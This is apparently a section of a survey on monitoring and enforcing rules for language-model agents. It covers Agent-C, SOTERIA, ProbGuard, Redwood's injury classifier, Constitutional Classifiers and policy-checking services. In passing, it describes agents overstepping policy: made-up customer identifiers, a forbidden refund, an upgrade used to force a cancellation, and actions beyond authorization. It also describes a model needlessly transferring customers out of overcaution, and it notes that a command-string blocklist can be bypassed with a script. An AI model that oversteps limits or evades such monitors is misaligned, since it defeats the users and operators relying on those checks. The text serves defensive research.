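Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet the rate of safe success stayed below 6% in every case. They conclude that the verifier detects violations but the actor can't find a compliant alternative. Dantas and colleagues suggest instead that the agents found other unsafe routes, and they warn that the finding comes from only this one study.

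Both explanations omit the results without a verifier, shown in the first column. Safe success was already close to zero there, so there were almost no safe successes for the verifier to eliminate. The verifier didn't reduce overall success much either, and for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, it raised safe success from 0.7% to about 5%. The study provides little evidence that enforcement itself made these agents fail.

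Much of the problem seems to lie in what the verifier counted as a violation. In one retail task without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the agent searched the database for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The search succeeded, and the agent got full credit for the task. Made-up identifiers like these accounted for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail tasks. But the verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer, because the agent needs such searches to identify the customer.

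The 94% interception rate seems to cover a narrower set of violations than the audit does. Sah and colleagues report made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. If the verifier had stopped 94% of those violations, it would have rejected around ten thousand proposals from this model alone. The whole study had only about 2,400 runs of one or more consecutive rejections. The audit is also weakened by its use of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, to cross-check the script's labels.

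### Recovery after a blocked action

A blocked agent can still complete its task if it finds a permitted way to continue. Sah and colleagues call this recovery and report rates from almost zero to 21%. The low end is based on very few cases. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of zero in retail tasks comes from three safety rejections, while in airline tasks the model recovered from 8 of 25 (32%).

These rates also count any later success, safe or not, and they mean little without the success rate of agents that were not blocked. Across both designs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of the episodes with rejections and no other errors, compared with 21.3% of the episodes with neither. The success rate was 13.1% with errors from the tools themselves, such as badly formed calls, and 7.7% when rejections and tool errors occurred together. Harder tasks may produce more of both, so the rejections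 may not have caused even these differences.

In one airline task, a customer demanded a refund for a flight that he said he had booked ten hours earlier. The database showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, too old for a refund. The agent started to process the refund anyway, and the verifier rejected the call. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and transferred him to a human. This counted as a full success because the correct outcome was to leave the reservation alone, and an agent recovers from a block most easily when it should refuse the request.

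After three rejections in the same turn, the designs let the actor's last proposal through. This removes any guarantee, but it affected only 28 episodes, less than 1.5% of those with a verifier. When Sah and colleagues counted these episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by one. The verifier's reason for rejection was the same each time in these episodes, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

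The "tax" in the study's title is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the simplest design, which has neither a verifier nor a planner. On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's average rose from 32,500 tokens per episode to about 90,000. Part of this increase comes from the planner, so the figures overstate how much computation verification alone adds.

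### Replacing the verifier with a logical check

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules using a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied, instead of a model's judgment. Agent-C has a small language for rules such as "before A, B must have happened" and "after A, B must happen". Rules can also refer to stored data. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully searched for a customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer.

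This rule stops an agent that has looked up one customer from opening another customer's order. It can't detect that the agent made up an email address, because the trace records only tool calls, not the customer's messages.

Agent-C tests whether the trace, with the proposed call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. The same test defines the safety part cl(P) of a property P. As in that definition, the continuation may contain results that the real tools would never return, so passing the test doesn't mean that the agent can finish.

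If a call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. If Agent-C can access the model's internal probabilities, it can go back to the start of the call and make the same choice less likely. With commercial models, it has to resubmit the whole prompt. When the attempts run out, the agent gets an error message, and the forbidden call still doesn't run. Going back to the start of the call worked slightly better than resubmitting the prompt. With the small model Qwen3-8B, safe success on the retail tasks was 42%, compared with 37%.

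Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025). An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For instance, a call to cancel a reservation might trigger a check of the reservation's age, and the response might be to reject the call. The table gives percentages for ordinary τ-bench tasks. Agents without a monitor still had the policy in their instructions.

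| Model and tasks | Conformance, no monitor | Safe success, no monitor | Safe success, AgentSpec | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | not tested | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | not tested | 73.6 |
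| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | not tested | 42.8 |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% throughout. Safe success roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B, so this model often found a permitted way to continue. The stronger models gained much less. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline tasks, but preventing these violations raised its safe success by only 1.5 percentage points, about as much as the reported margin of error. In most of those tasks, the monitor prevented the violation but the model still failed the task.

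AgentSpec reached 84% conformance with Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks and 79% on the airline tasks. For example, it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues say that monitors of this type can't express conditions on stored data, but they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's safe success was slightly higher than Agent-C's despite the violations.

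The advantage of enforcement was clearer when customers tried to make the agent break the policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such tasks for each domain. In one, a customer insists on a refund to his PayPal account instead of to the credit card he paid with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue this refund although its instructions forbade it. Without a monitor, it carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks and broke some rule in 13. With Agent-C, it did neither in any task.

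### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A monitor that only rejects calls may leave the agent without a way forward. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, therefore has the model first write a plan, a short program with branches for different tool results. A theorem prover tries to show that every path through the plan obeys the rules, that every call has valid arguments, and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.

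One plan for cancelling a reservation looks it up, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking is at most 24 hours old. The prover rejects this plan before any tool runs because the plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown. Once a plan passes, the agent uses it as a guide but may depart from it. Whether or not the agent follows the plan, a monitor tests every tool call, including calls made under plans that the prover couldn't fully verify.

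He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. From Toolathlon they chose tasks involving files, documents and a command line. They wrote 24 rules for the airline tasks, 33 for the shop tasks and 41 for Toolathlon, and each set took a few hours. A language model drafted the formulas, and people checked and completed them. SOTERIA reached 100% conformance in every setting. The table shows safe success rates, in percent, without a monitor and with SOTERIA.

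| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Toolathlon, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 → 62.0 | 34.2 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

To find out which part of the system was responsible, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

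| Version | Safe success, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| no plan and no monitor | 34% | 28% |
| unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| verified plan | 46% | 32% |
| verified plan with ready-made parts for standard procedures | 50% | 38% |
| the same with the monitor | 60% | 62% |

Having a plan helped, but verifying it added one task out of 50 for one model and none for the other. The monitor produced the largest single gain. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but more than a third of the earlier completions broke a rule. This is the best evidence in these studies that agents can recover from blocked calls, at least when they have a plan to return to.

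The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan contributes to recovery. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, which blocks calls but offers no plan. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, safe success averaged 50.8% with SOTERIA and 48.0% with AgentSpec. The confidence intervals overlapped, so any advantage of verified plans over simple blocking is uncertain for this model.

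In the retail tasks, plans may have helped by making the agent less cautious, which has little to do with violations. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 was often too cautious. In one task, it made eleven lookups and had everything it needed to exchange an item, but then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required database change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With SOTERIA it always did, because the plan specified which change to make and when.

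Planning also costs money. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12 cents per task with SOTERIA and 3 cents without, because the system writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, the agent was cheaper with SOTERIA than without it for all four models.

Toolathlon is also where enforcement visibly reduced the number of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks when unguarded, 5 of them without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA it completed 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 7 to 4. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the violations mattered. Some Toolathlon rules forbid serious mistakes, such as deleting an entire database table, but many only require precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it. A user who didn't care about such precautions would prefer the unguarded agent because it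 finished more tasks.

### What full conformance measures

Agent-C and SOTERIA block every call that would break one of their rules, and the researchers measured conformance against the same rules. A result of 100% therefore mainly confirms that the monitor works as intended. It doesn't show that the agent followed the airline's written policy, because a formula can differ from the sentence it is meant to express. He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

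The published rules still differ from the airline's policy in places. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula for this rule accepts either amount, and the formula for flight status accepts either status, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still conform perfectly to the rules.

In another airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it could be cancelled, then cancelled it. According to He and colleagues, the upgrade is a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have stopped the agent because the agent hadn't checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But none of the 24 airline rules forbids the upgrade itself, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and made the check could have cancelled without breaking a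 rule.

A rule may also depend on information that only the agent supplies. τ-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes. Since the conversation isn't part of the tool trace, Kamath and colleagues added a tool with which the agent records that the customer has agreed. The monitor can ensure that this record exists before the change goes through, but it can't verify that the customer agreed.

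These gaps matter less if people can find and close them, and 24 short formulas are much easier to inspect than a language model. But someone has to notice each gap, and Dantas and colleagues identify translating requirements into logic as the main bottleneck. The safe success rate has the same problem, because "safe" means only that the agent broke none of the formulas.

### Obligations that blocking cannot meet

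Nearly all of the rules so far forbid a call until something else has happened. One of the Toolathlon rules works in the other direction. After writing a file, the agent must read it back to make sure that the contents are right:

∀w ∈ Write : ∃r ∈ Read : w ≺ r ∧ r.path = w.path

The rule that an agent must read the files it has written is a liveness property, because after any finite trace the agent could still read them. No single call breaks the rule. Gemini 3 Flash broke it in a task that took only two calls. It fetched a list of experiments, wrote the results to a file, and stopped without reading the file. A monitor could have prevented the violation only by blocking the write, which the task required.

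Holding the write back until the agent reads the file, as an edit automaton would, also fails, because the agent would read the old contents or find no file. A monitor could make the read call itself. That would satisfy the formula, but it would serve the formula's purpose only if the agent then compared the file's contents with the intended contents.

SOTERIA handles the rule in two other ways. Its prover accepts a plan only if every path that ends contains the required read, and its monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends. This final check turns the obligation into something close to a safety property: the agent must not finish while a read is outstanding. A system can enforce this by refusing to accept the agent's work as finished, but it can't make the agent do the read. Agent-C marks such sessions as ended in error, and its correctness theorem covers only sessions that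 end normally.

SOTERIA had no violations of the read-back rule in He and colleagues' tests, partly because of how the agents behaved. Their claim that the monitor guarantees conformance even when the agent departs from its plan can hold only for rules that the monitor can enforce by blocking a call.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor that checks one call at a time may also act too late. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *ProbGuard* to AgentSpec and similar systems, which respond only when a violation has occurred or is about to. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the monitor responds only when the ten minutes are nearly over, the robot may be too far away to get back in time.

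ProbGuard estimates the risk of unsafe behavior before it happens. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and define which combinations are unsafe. The system counts how often each combination led to another in records of earlier runs. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a chosen threshold.

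Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next turns the stove off in 80% of cases and leaves the room in 20%. Once outside, it comes back in time in 70% of cases and stays away too long in 30%. With p for the risk of an eventual violation from the kitchen and q for the risk from outside,

p = 0.2q and q = 0.3 + 0.7p

which gives q ≈ 0.35 and p ≈ 0.07. With a threshold of 80%, the monitor does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen, where it stays safe with a probability of 93%. It intervenes as soon as the robot leaves, when the probability drops to 65%.

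In tests with household agents, asking the agent to reconsider at such moments reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as without a monitor. The strictest setting, which halted the agent instead, reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but agents completed fewer tasks than when asked to reconsider. In simulated driving, the system warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms.

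These reductions are well short of the 100% conformance of Agent-C and SOTERIA, but the tasks are different. An airline's monitor can wait until the last moment, because the forbidden event is itself a tool call that it can block. In a kitchen, as on an aircraft, the monitor has to act early, and most households have no equation for calculating the last safe moment. Learned frequencies can replace the equation only as long as the agent and its surroundings behave as they did in the recorded runs, and a new version of the language model may behave differently.

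### Effects outside the monitored interface

In τ-bench, the agent can change the database only through the listed tools, so a monitor on those tools covers every change the agent can make. Agents with a command line or internet access have many other routes to data, and a rule about one interface gives no protection when an agent reaches the same data through another. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had acted beyond what they were authorized to do.

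A single interface can also offer many ways to do the same thing. One Toolathlon rule blocks any command that contains one of four strings, such as "rm -rf", to prevent destructive deletion on the command line. An agent could write and run a short script that deletes the same files without using any of those strings. Schneider requires a monitor's definition of "send" to include every way of sending. This requirement is easy to meet for a reservation system with fifteen tools. For an agent that can write and run its own programs, engineers would have to place the monitor where the files change, for instance in the operating system, or keep the agent away from files it must not delete.

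## Studies of rules that depend on meaning

Unlike a tool call, a harmful reply has no fixed form that a monitor could check against a formula. The same sentence about a chemical can be harmless in a school lesson and dangerous in an answer to someone who wants to build a weapon. Some researchers therefore train a classifier to imitate people's judgments and use it as the monitor. Others translate an organization's existing rules from ordinary language into logic.

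### Training against catastrophes

A system that fails once in a million cases performs very well on average, but a single failure could still do irreversible damage. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes treating such failures separately from ordinary mistakes. Training would aim to prevent catastrophes in every situation, while the system's other behavior would only have to be good on average.

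Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, describe what designers need to train a system to avoid catastrophic failures. They need a measure of average performance, a notion of catastrophic failure, and overseers who can recognize a catastrophe in any new example. The overseers may be too expensive to check every output in use. People might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards.

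If nothing that happens later can make up for a catastrophe, "no catastrophe ever happens" is a safety property. Unlike the rule against reading outside an array, it has no formula that defines which traces it forbids. It forbids the traces that the overseers would call catastrophic, much as human judges define the errors in the contest over images of birds and bicycles.

Christiano suggested having a red team (people or programs that act as adversaries) search for situations in which the system would fail. The designers train the system on what the red team finds, and then the red team searches again. Christiano warned that this approach has serious problems and can't work on its own, though other techniques might complement it. One difficulty is that the red team must find each kind of failure before it occurs in use.

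Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the aim itself in a comment on the 2019 repost of *Learning with catastrophes*. He thought that even an agent with little ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, provided it was corrigible (roughly, that it let people correct it). A separate effort to prevent catastrophes would then be unnecessary, but only for someone who already knew how to build a corrigible agent, and corrigibility seems no easier to write as a formula than harm.

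### Stories without injuries

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried the idea on a deliberately simple task that Christiano had proposed. A language model receives three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. The models were small even for 2022, so the results are out of date as a measure of what classifiers can do. They are still useful because they cover missed injuries, needless rejections and loss of quality for the same system.

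The stories came from a fan-fiction website. Each snippet consisted of the three sentences and a continuation, and contractors labeled it as injurious, harmless or "unsure". The researchers then trained a classifier with 304 million parameters on 166,210 labeled snippets, counting "unsure" as injurious. The classifier scores each new snippet between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the continuation and the language model writes another.

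After training this first version, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

To choose the threshold, the researchers had contractors compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, where a result of 50% meant that they liked both equally. The researchers took the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the result was still above 48%. This was about 0.002, so the system discarded a continuation unless the classifier was almost certain that it was harmless.

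They tested four versions on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| Classifier's training | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Quality compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| labeled stories only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| plus attacks written by contractors | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| plus paraphrased attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| plus attacks written with the tool | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

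The filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets with almost no loss of quality, because most stories can continue in many harmless ways. During generation, the system discarded 50 to 60% of the proposed continuations, so it needed 2 to 2.5 proposals for each one it accepted. A question with only one useful answer would leave far less room to reject harmless text. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to this strict threshold and say that it may not carry over to open-ended text.

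Misses were rare but did occur, with two in 100,033 snippets, or about 20 in a million. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be more than three times as high.

The table also shows no benefit from the training against attacks. The first version already missed only two snippets, so a random sample of stories couldn't reveal the difference. The benefit appeared when people tried to fool the classifier. Without the tool, contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a snippet that fooled the first version and 44 minutes to find one that fooled the last. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes.

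The remaining failures also seemed less serious. The worst of ten attacks on the first version of the classifier clearly mentioned a lost hand, while the worst of ten on the last version only implied that a character's father had died. But one researcher rated these examples subjectively, and when team members attacked the final classifier themselves, they still got descriptions of direct injuries past it.

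### Classifiers on deployed chatbots

AI companies now use classifiers to keep chatbots from helping with the most dangerous requests, such as those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version by Anthropic. The developers use a "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and permissible content to generate synthetic training examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as the model writes it. If the definition of harmful content changes, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

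The constitution is a specification in ordinary language. It is much shorter than a description of everything a chatbot should do, but no theorem prover can use it. The classifier learns from examples that the constitution helped to produce, so its decisions can differ from the constitution's rules in ways nobody intended.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of queries in ordinary use and increased computation by 23%. The paper's new design judges each output together with the request that led to it. It also checks most conversations with very little computation, using a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already computes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.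 If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines both scores.

Like any halting monitor, the system has to classify a trace before it is finished, which complicates training. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. The training labels apply to whole conversations and don't mark where the harm starts, so ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that it barely penalizes the probe for treating the beginning of a harmful answer as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for confidently flagging a harmless answer.

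The researchers compared four systems, including their own reconstruction of the earlier one. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as serious if a single strategy produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the reconstruction | Serious attacks found | Refusals in ordinary use |
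|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction of the earlier system | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| one classifier for input and output together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the reconstruction also added about 23% to the cost of running the chatbot, the newest system would add less than 1%. In a trial on a month of real traffic ending on January 1, 2026, the newest system flagged one query in 2,000 (0.05%). Some of those queries were presumably dangerous, so the share of wrongful refusals was lower. Comparing this rate with the earlier 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the reconstruction refused only 0.073%.

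The gain in robustness is less certain. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the reconstruction, 198,000 attempts should produce about 3.7 serious attacks, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The attempts also weren't independent, and the red-teamers' questions and rewards changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the organized red-teaming used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks (strategies that consistently work on most of the target questions) against the third system in the table.

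Red-teaming counts successful strategies, not missed outputs. The closest figure for missed outputs comes from about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain forbidden information. The probe alone let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of these cases, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. An attack counted as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, although some harmful text might already have appeared. Language models graded the answers, so the probe was measured against the judgments of other learned systems.

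### What a learned judge can guarantee

Write H for the set of conversations that people would call harmful and J for the set that the classifier rejects. A monitor that always obeys the classifier guarantees that no complete conversation in J reaches the user. To guarantee that no harmful one does, H must lie entirely inside J. A test measures something weaker, the probability of a miss

Pr(x ∉ J | x ∈ H)

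for conversations x drawn in the same way as the test examples. In the injury experiment, this was about 0.1% for snippets from fan fiction. Even if the rate is tiny, H can contain conversations that the classifier accepts, and an attacker who finds one can use it again and again. For that attacker the miss rate is 100%.

A verification tool can't close this gap because it would need a formula for H, and if such a formula existed, the monitor could check it directly without a classifier. Also, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can interpret harmful requests that no filter with much less computing power can detect.

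*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, makes the same distinction and states that soundness is only probabilistic if the final check is a learned judge. It also states that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. The injury classifiers did much better than that on random stories, so the claim about rates depends on the task. The objection in principle applies to any task, because no measured rate covers all traces.

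People don't always need a guarantee. A filter that misses one dangerous answer in a thousand may be a great improvement over no filter, especially if each attempt takes an attacker hours and risks discovery. The same miss rate is much less reassuring for an outcome that must never happen.

### How well models translate rules into logic

Many organizations have written rules about what their employees may promise or do. If a language model could translate these rules into formulas, a solver could apply the formulas exactly, and translation would be the only learned step. *Position* argues that this arrangement leaves decisions to a sound checker, as when a proof assistant accepts or rejects each step that a model proposes. But if a formula has the wrong meaning, the checker will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

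Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck, partly because only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations are semantically correct on one benchmark. That figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested the translation of small planning problems rather than safety rules. Each problem is described in English, such as how some blocks are stacked and how a robot arm should rearrange them, and the model must write the same problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning.

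Many different PDDL files can describe the same problem, so the researchers couldn't simply compare texts. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that the goal implies, and tests whether the two graphs match. By this standard, GPT-4o produced:

- 96.1% files with valid syntax
- 94.4% files that a planner could solve
- 24.8% files that described the right problem

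The gap between the last two lines is dangerous because, in about 70% of cases, a planner would have found a correct plan for the wrong problem, with no error message.

The upper figure, 34.2%, comes from a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after additional training on the task. The range therefore compares two models from 2024 and does not measure how well current ones translate. The models also failed partly because they kept giving objects types, as many published PDDL examples do, although the planning domain in their instructions had none. When Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, accuracy rose considerably.

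Dantas and colleagues cite studies of temporal logic that show the same pattern of good syntax and less reliable meaning. They found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Checking a chatbot against a written policy

A newer system from Amazon accepts that translations will sometimes be wrong and tries to detect when. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first posted in November 2025, present Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Language models first translate the policy into a set of logical rules M, which people can inspect and correct. For each answer, three language models then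 separately translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. If all three translations agree, a solver tests whether

M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that the conclusion follows from the policy and the premise. ARc approves the answer only in that case.

One of their examples is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, but anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

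| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she actually spends | $32.50 | $9 for credits and $23.125 in cash |
| After tax | $35.75 | about $35.34 |

She can afford the ticket if she buys credits, even though they reduce her discount. Two language models acting as judges accepted the chatbot's "no". ARc rejected it and returned a counterexample that used credits.

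An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, with policy rules that no person had corrected. They ran each test three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on incorrect ones:

| Method | Incorrect answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
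| ARc, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 6.8% |
| ARc with a single translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| three language-model judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier translation system | 1 | 75 | 1.3% |

ARc's developers summarize the first row as 99.4% "soundness". In logic, a sound method never approves a false conclusion, but here soundness means the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approves, which was only 14.9% for ARc. LINC was even more cautious, and it couldn't translate the text in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

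With a single translation, ARc was about as reliable as the language-model judges. The improvement came from withholding approval when translations disagreed, which also eliminated almost half of the correct approvals. ARc's 99.4% is based on wrongful approvals and Planetarium's 24.8% on faithful translations, so comparing them doesn't measure how much translation has improved. The newer result does show that a system can compensate for unreliable translation by abstaining, if its users can accept many abstentions. A company can pass the doubtful answers to its staff or have the chatbot revise them. When a model used ARc's feedback to revise its answers about six companies' policies, the share that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, although this isn't an independent measure of improvement because ARc also provided the feedback.

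People can improve the rules too. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrongful approvals from 2 to 0 in 62 tests and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. The sample is small, and the people who corrected the rules had seen some of the tests beforehand.

The case study also found problems that no translator could have solved. The policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but it doesn't say whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim one. One section denies refunds to everyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later section makes an exception for passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc flagged the contradiction between the resulting rules. Someone who knows what the airline intends has to settle such questions, just as seL4's developers had to correct their specification during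 the work on its proof.

Other methods look for translation errors without a correct translation to compare against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate rules from two Texas legal codes into logic, back into English and into logic again. A tool then checks whether the two formulas for each rule are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step went wrong. Equivalence makes the translation more likely to be right, but a model could still misread the rule at the start and repeat the mistake in the later steps.

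*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a learned model to translate each sentence into an intermediate form, which a fixed procedure then converts into temporal logic. The results of formal checks serve as a reward in training. The fixed procedure preserves the structure of the intermediate form, but whether that form captures the sentence's meaning still depends on the learned model.

All of these methods need a written rule. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that traffic law and requirements documents provide such rules, but that nobody had written down which patterns of conversation are forbidden when a user gradually draws a chatbot into giving harmful help. Whoever writes those rules has to decide when a conversation about a sensitive subject stops being legitimate, because translating a rule into logic can't settle that.

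### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose combining formal methods with AI on a much larger scale. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the modeled world. With W for the world model and S for the set of acceptable traces, the proof could establish a bound such as

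Pr_W(trace ∉ S) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest risk that people are willing to accept. This differs from a classifier's measured error rate because the bound covers everything that can happen in W, including situations that no tester has tried.

The guarantee requires a world model, W, and, as with a shield, is only as good as that model. An error in W can invalidate the bound without making the proof fail. Engineers have good equations for an aircraft near the ground and can measure how far reality departs from them. To prove that an answer about chemistry won't lead to harm, they would need a model of who reads it, what that person already knows and will do next.

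Harm to people is just as difficult to specify. S has to be a mathematical set, so its writers must replace "harm" with something that the world model represents. They could require that the concentration of a toxic gas in a room stay below a limit, which is easy to state but covers only one way of hurting someone. If they let a learned classifier decide which traces belong to S, the proof shows that the classifier would place the model's traces in S, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

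The verifier may be the smallest of these problems, because it may not have to analyze a huge neural network. CompCert uses an unverified procedure to assign registers and checks only the result, and SOTERIA checks a language model's plan before the agent acts. An AI system could similarly propose a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. This could work for a chemical plant or a power grid, where engineers already model the equipment and know which states to avoid. For a conversation, nobody has the world model or specification that such a proof would need.
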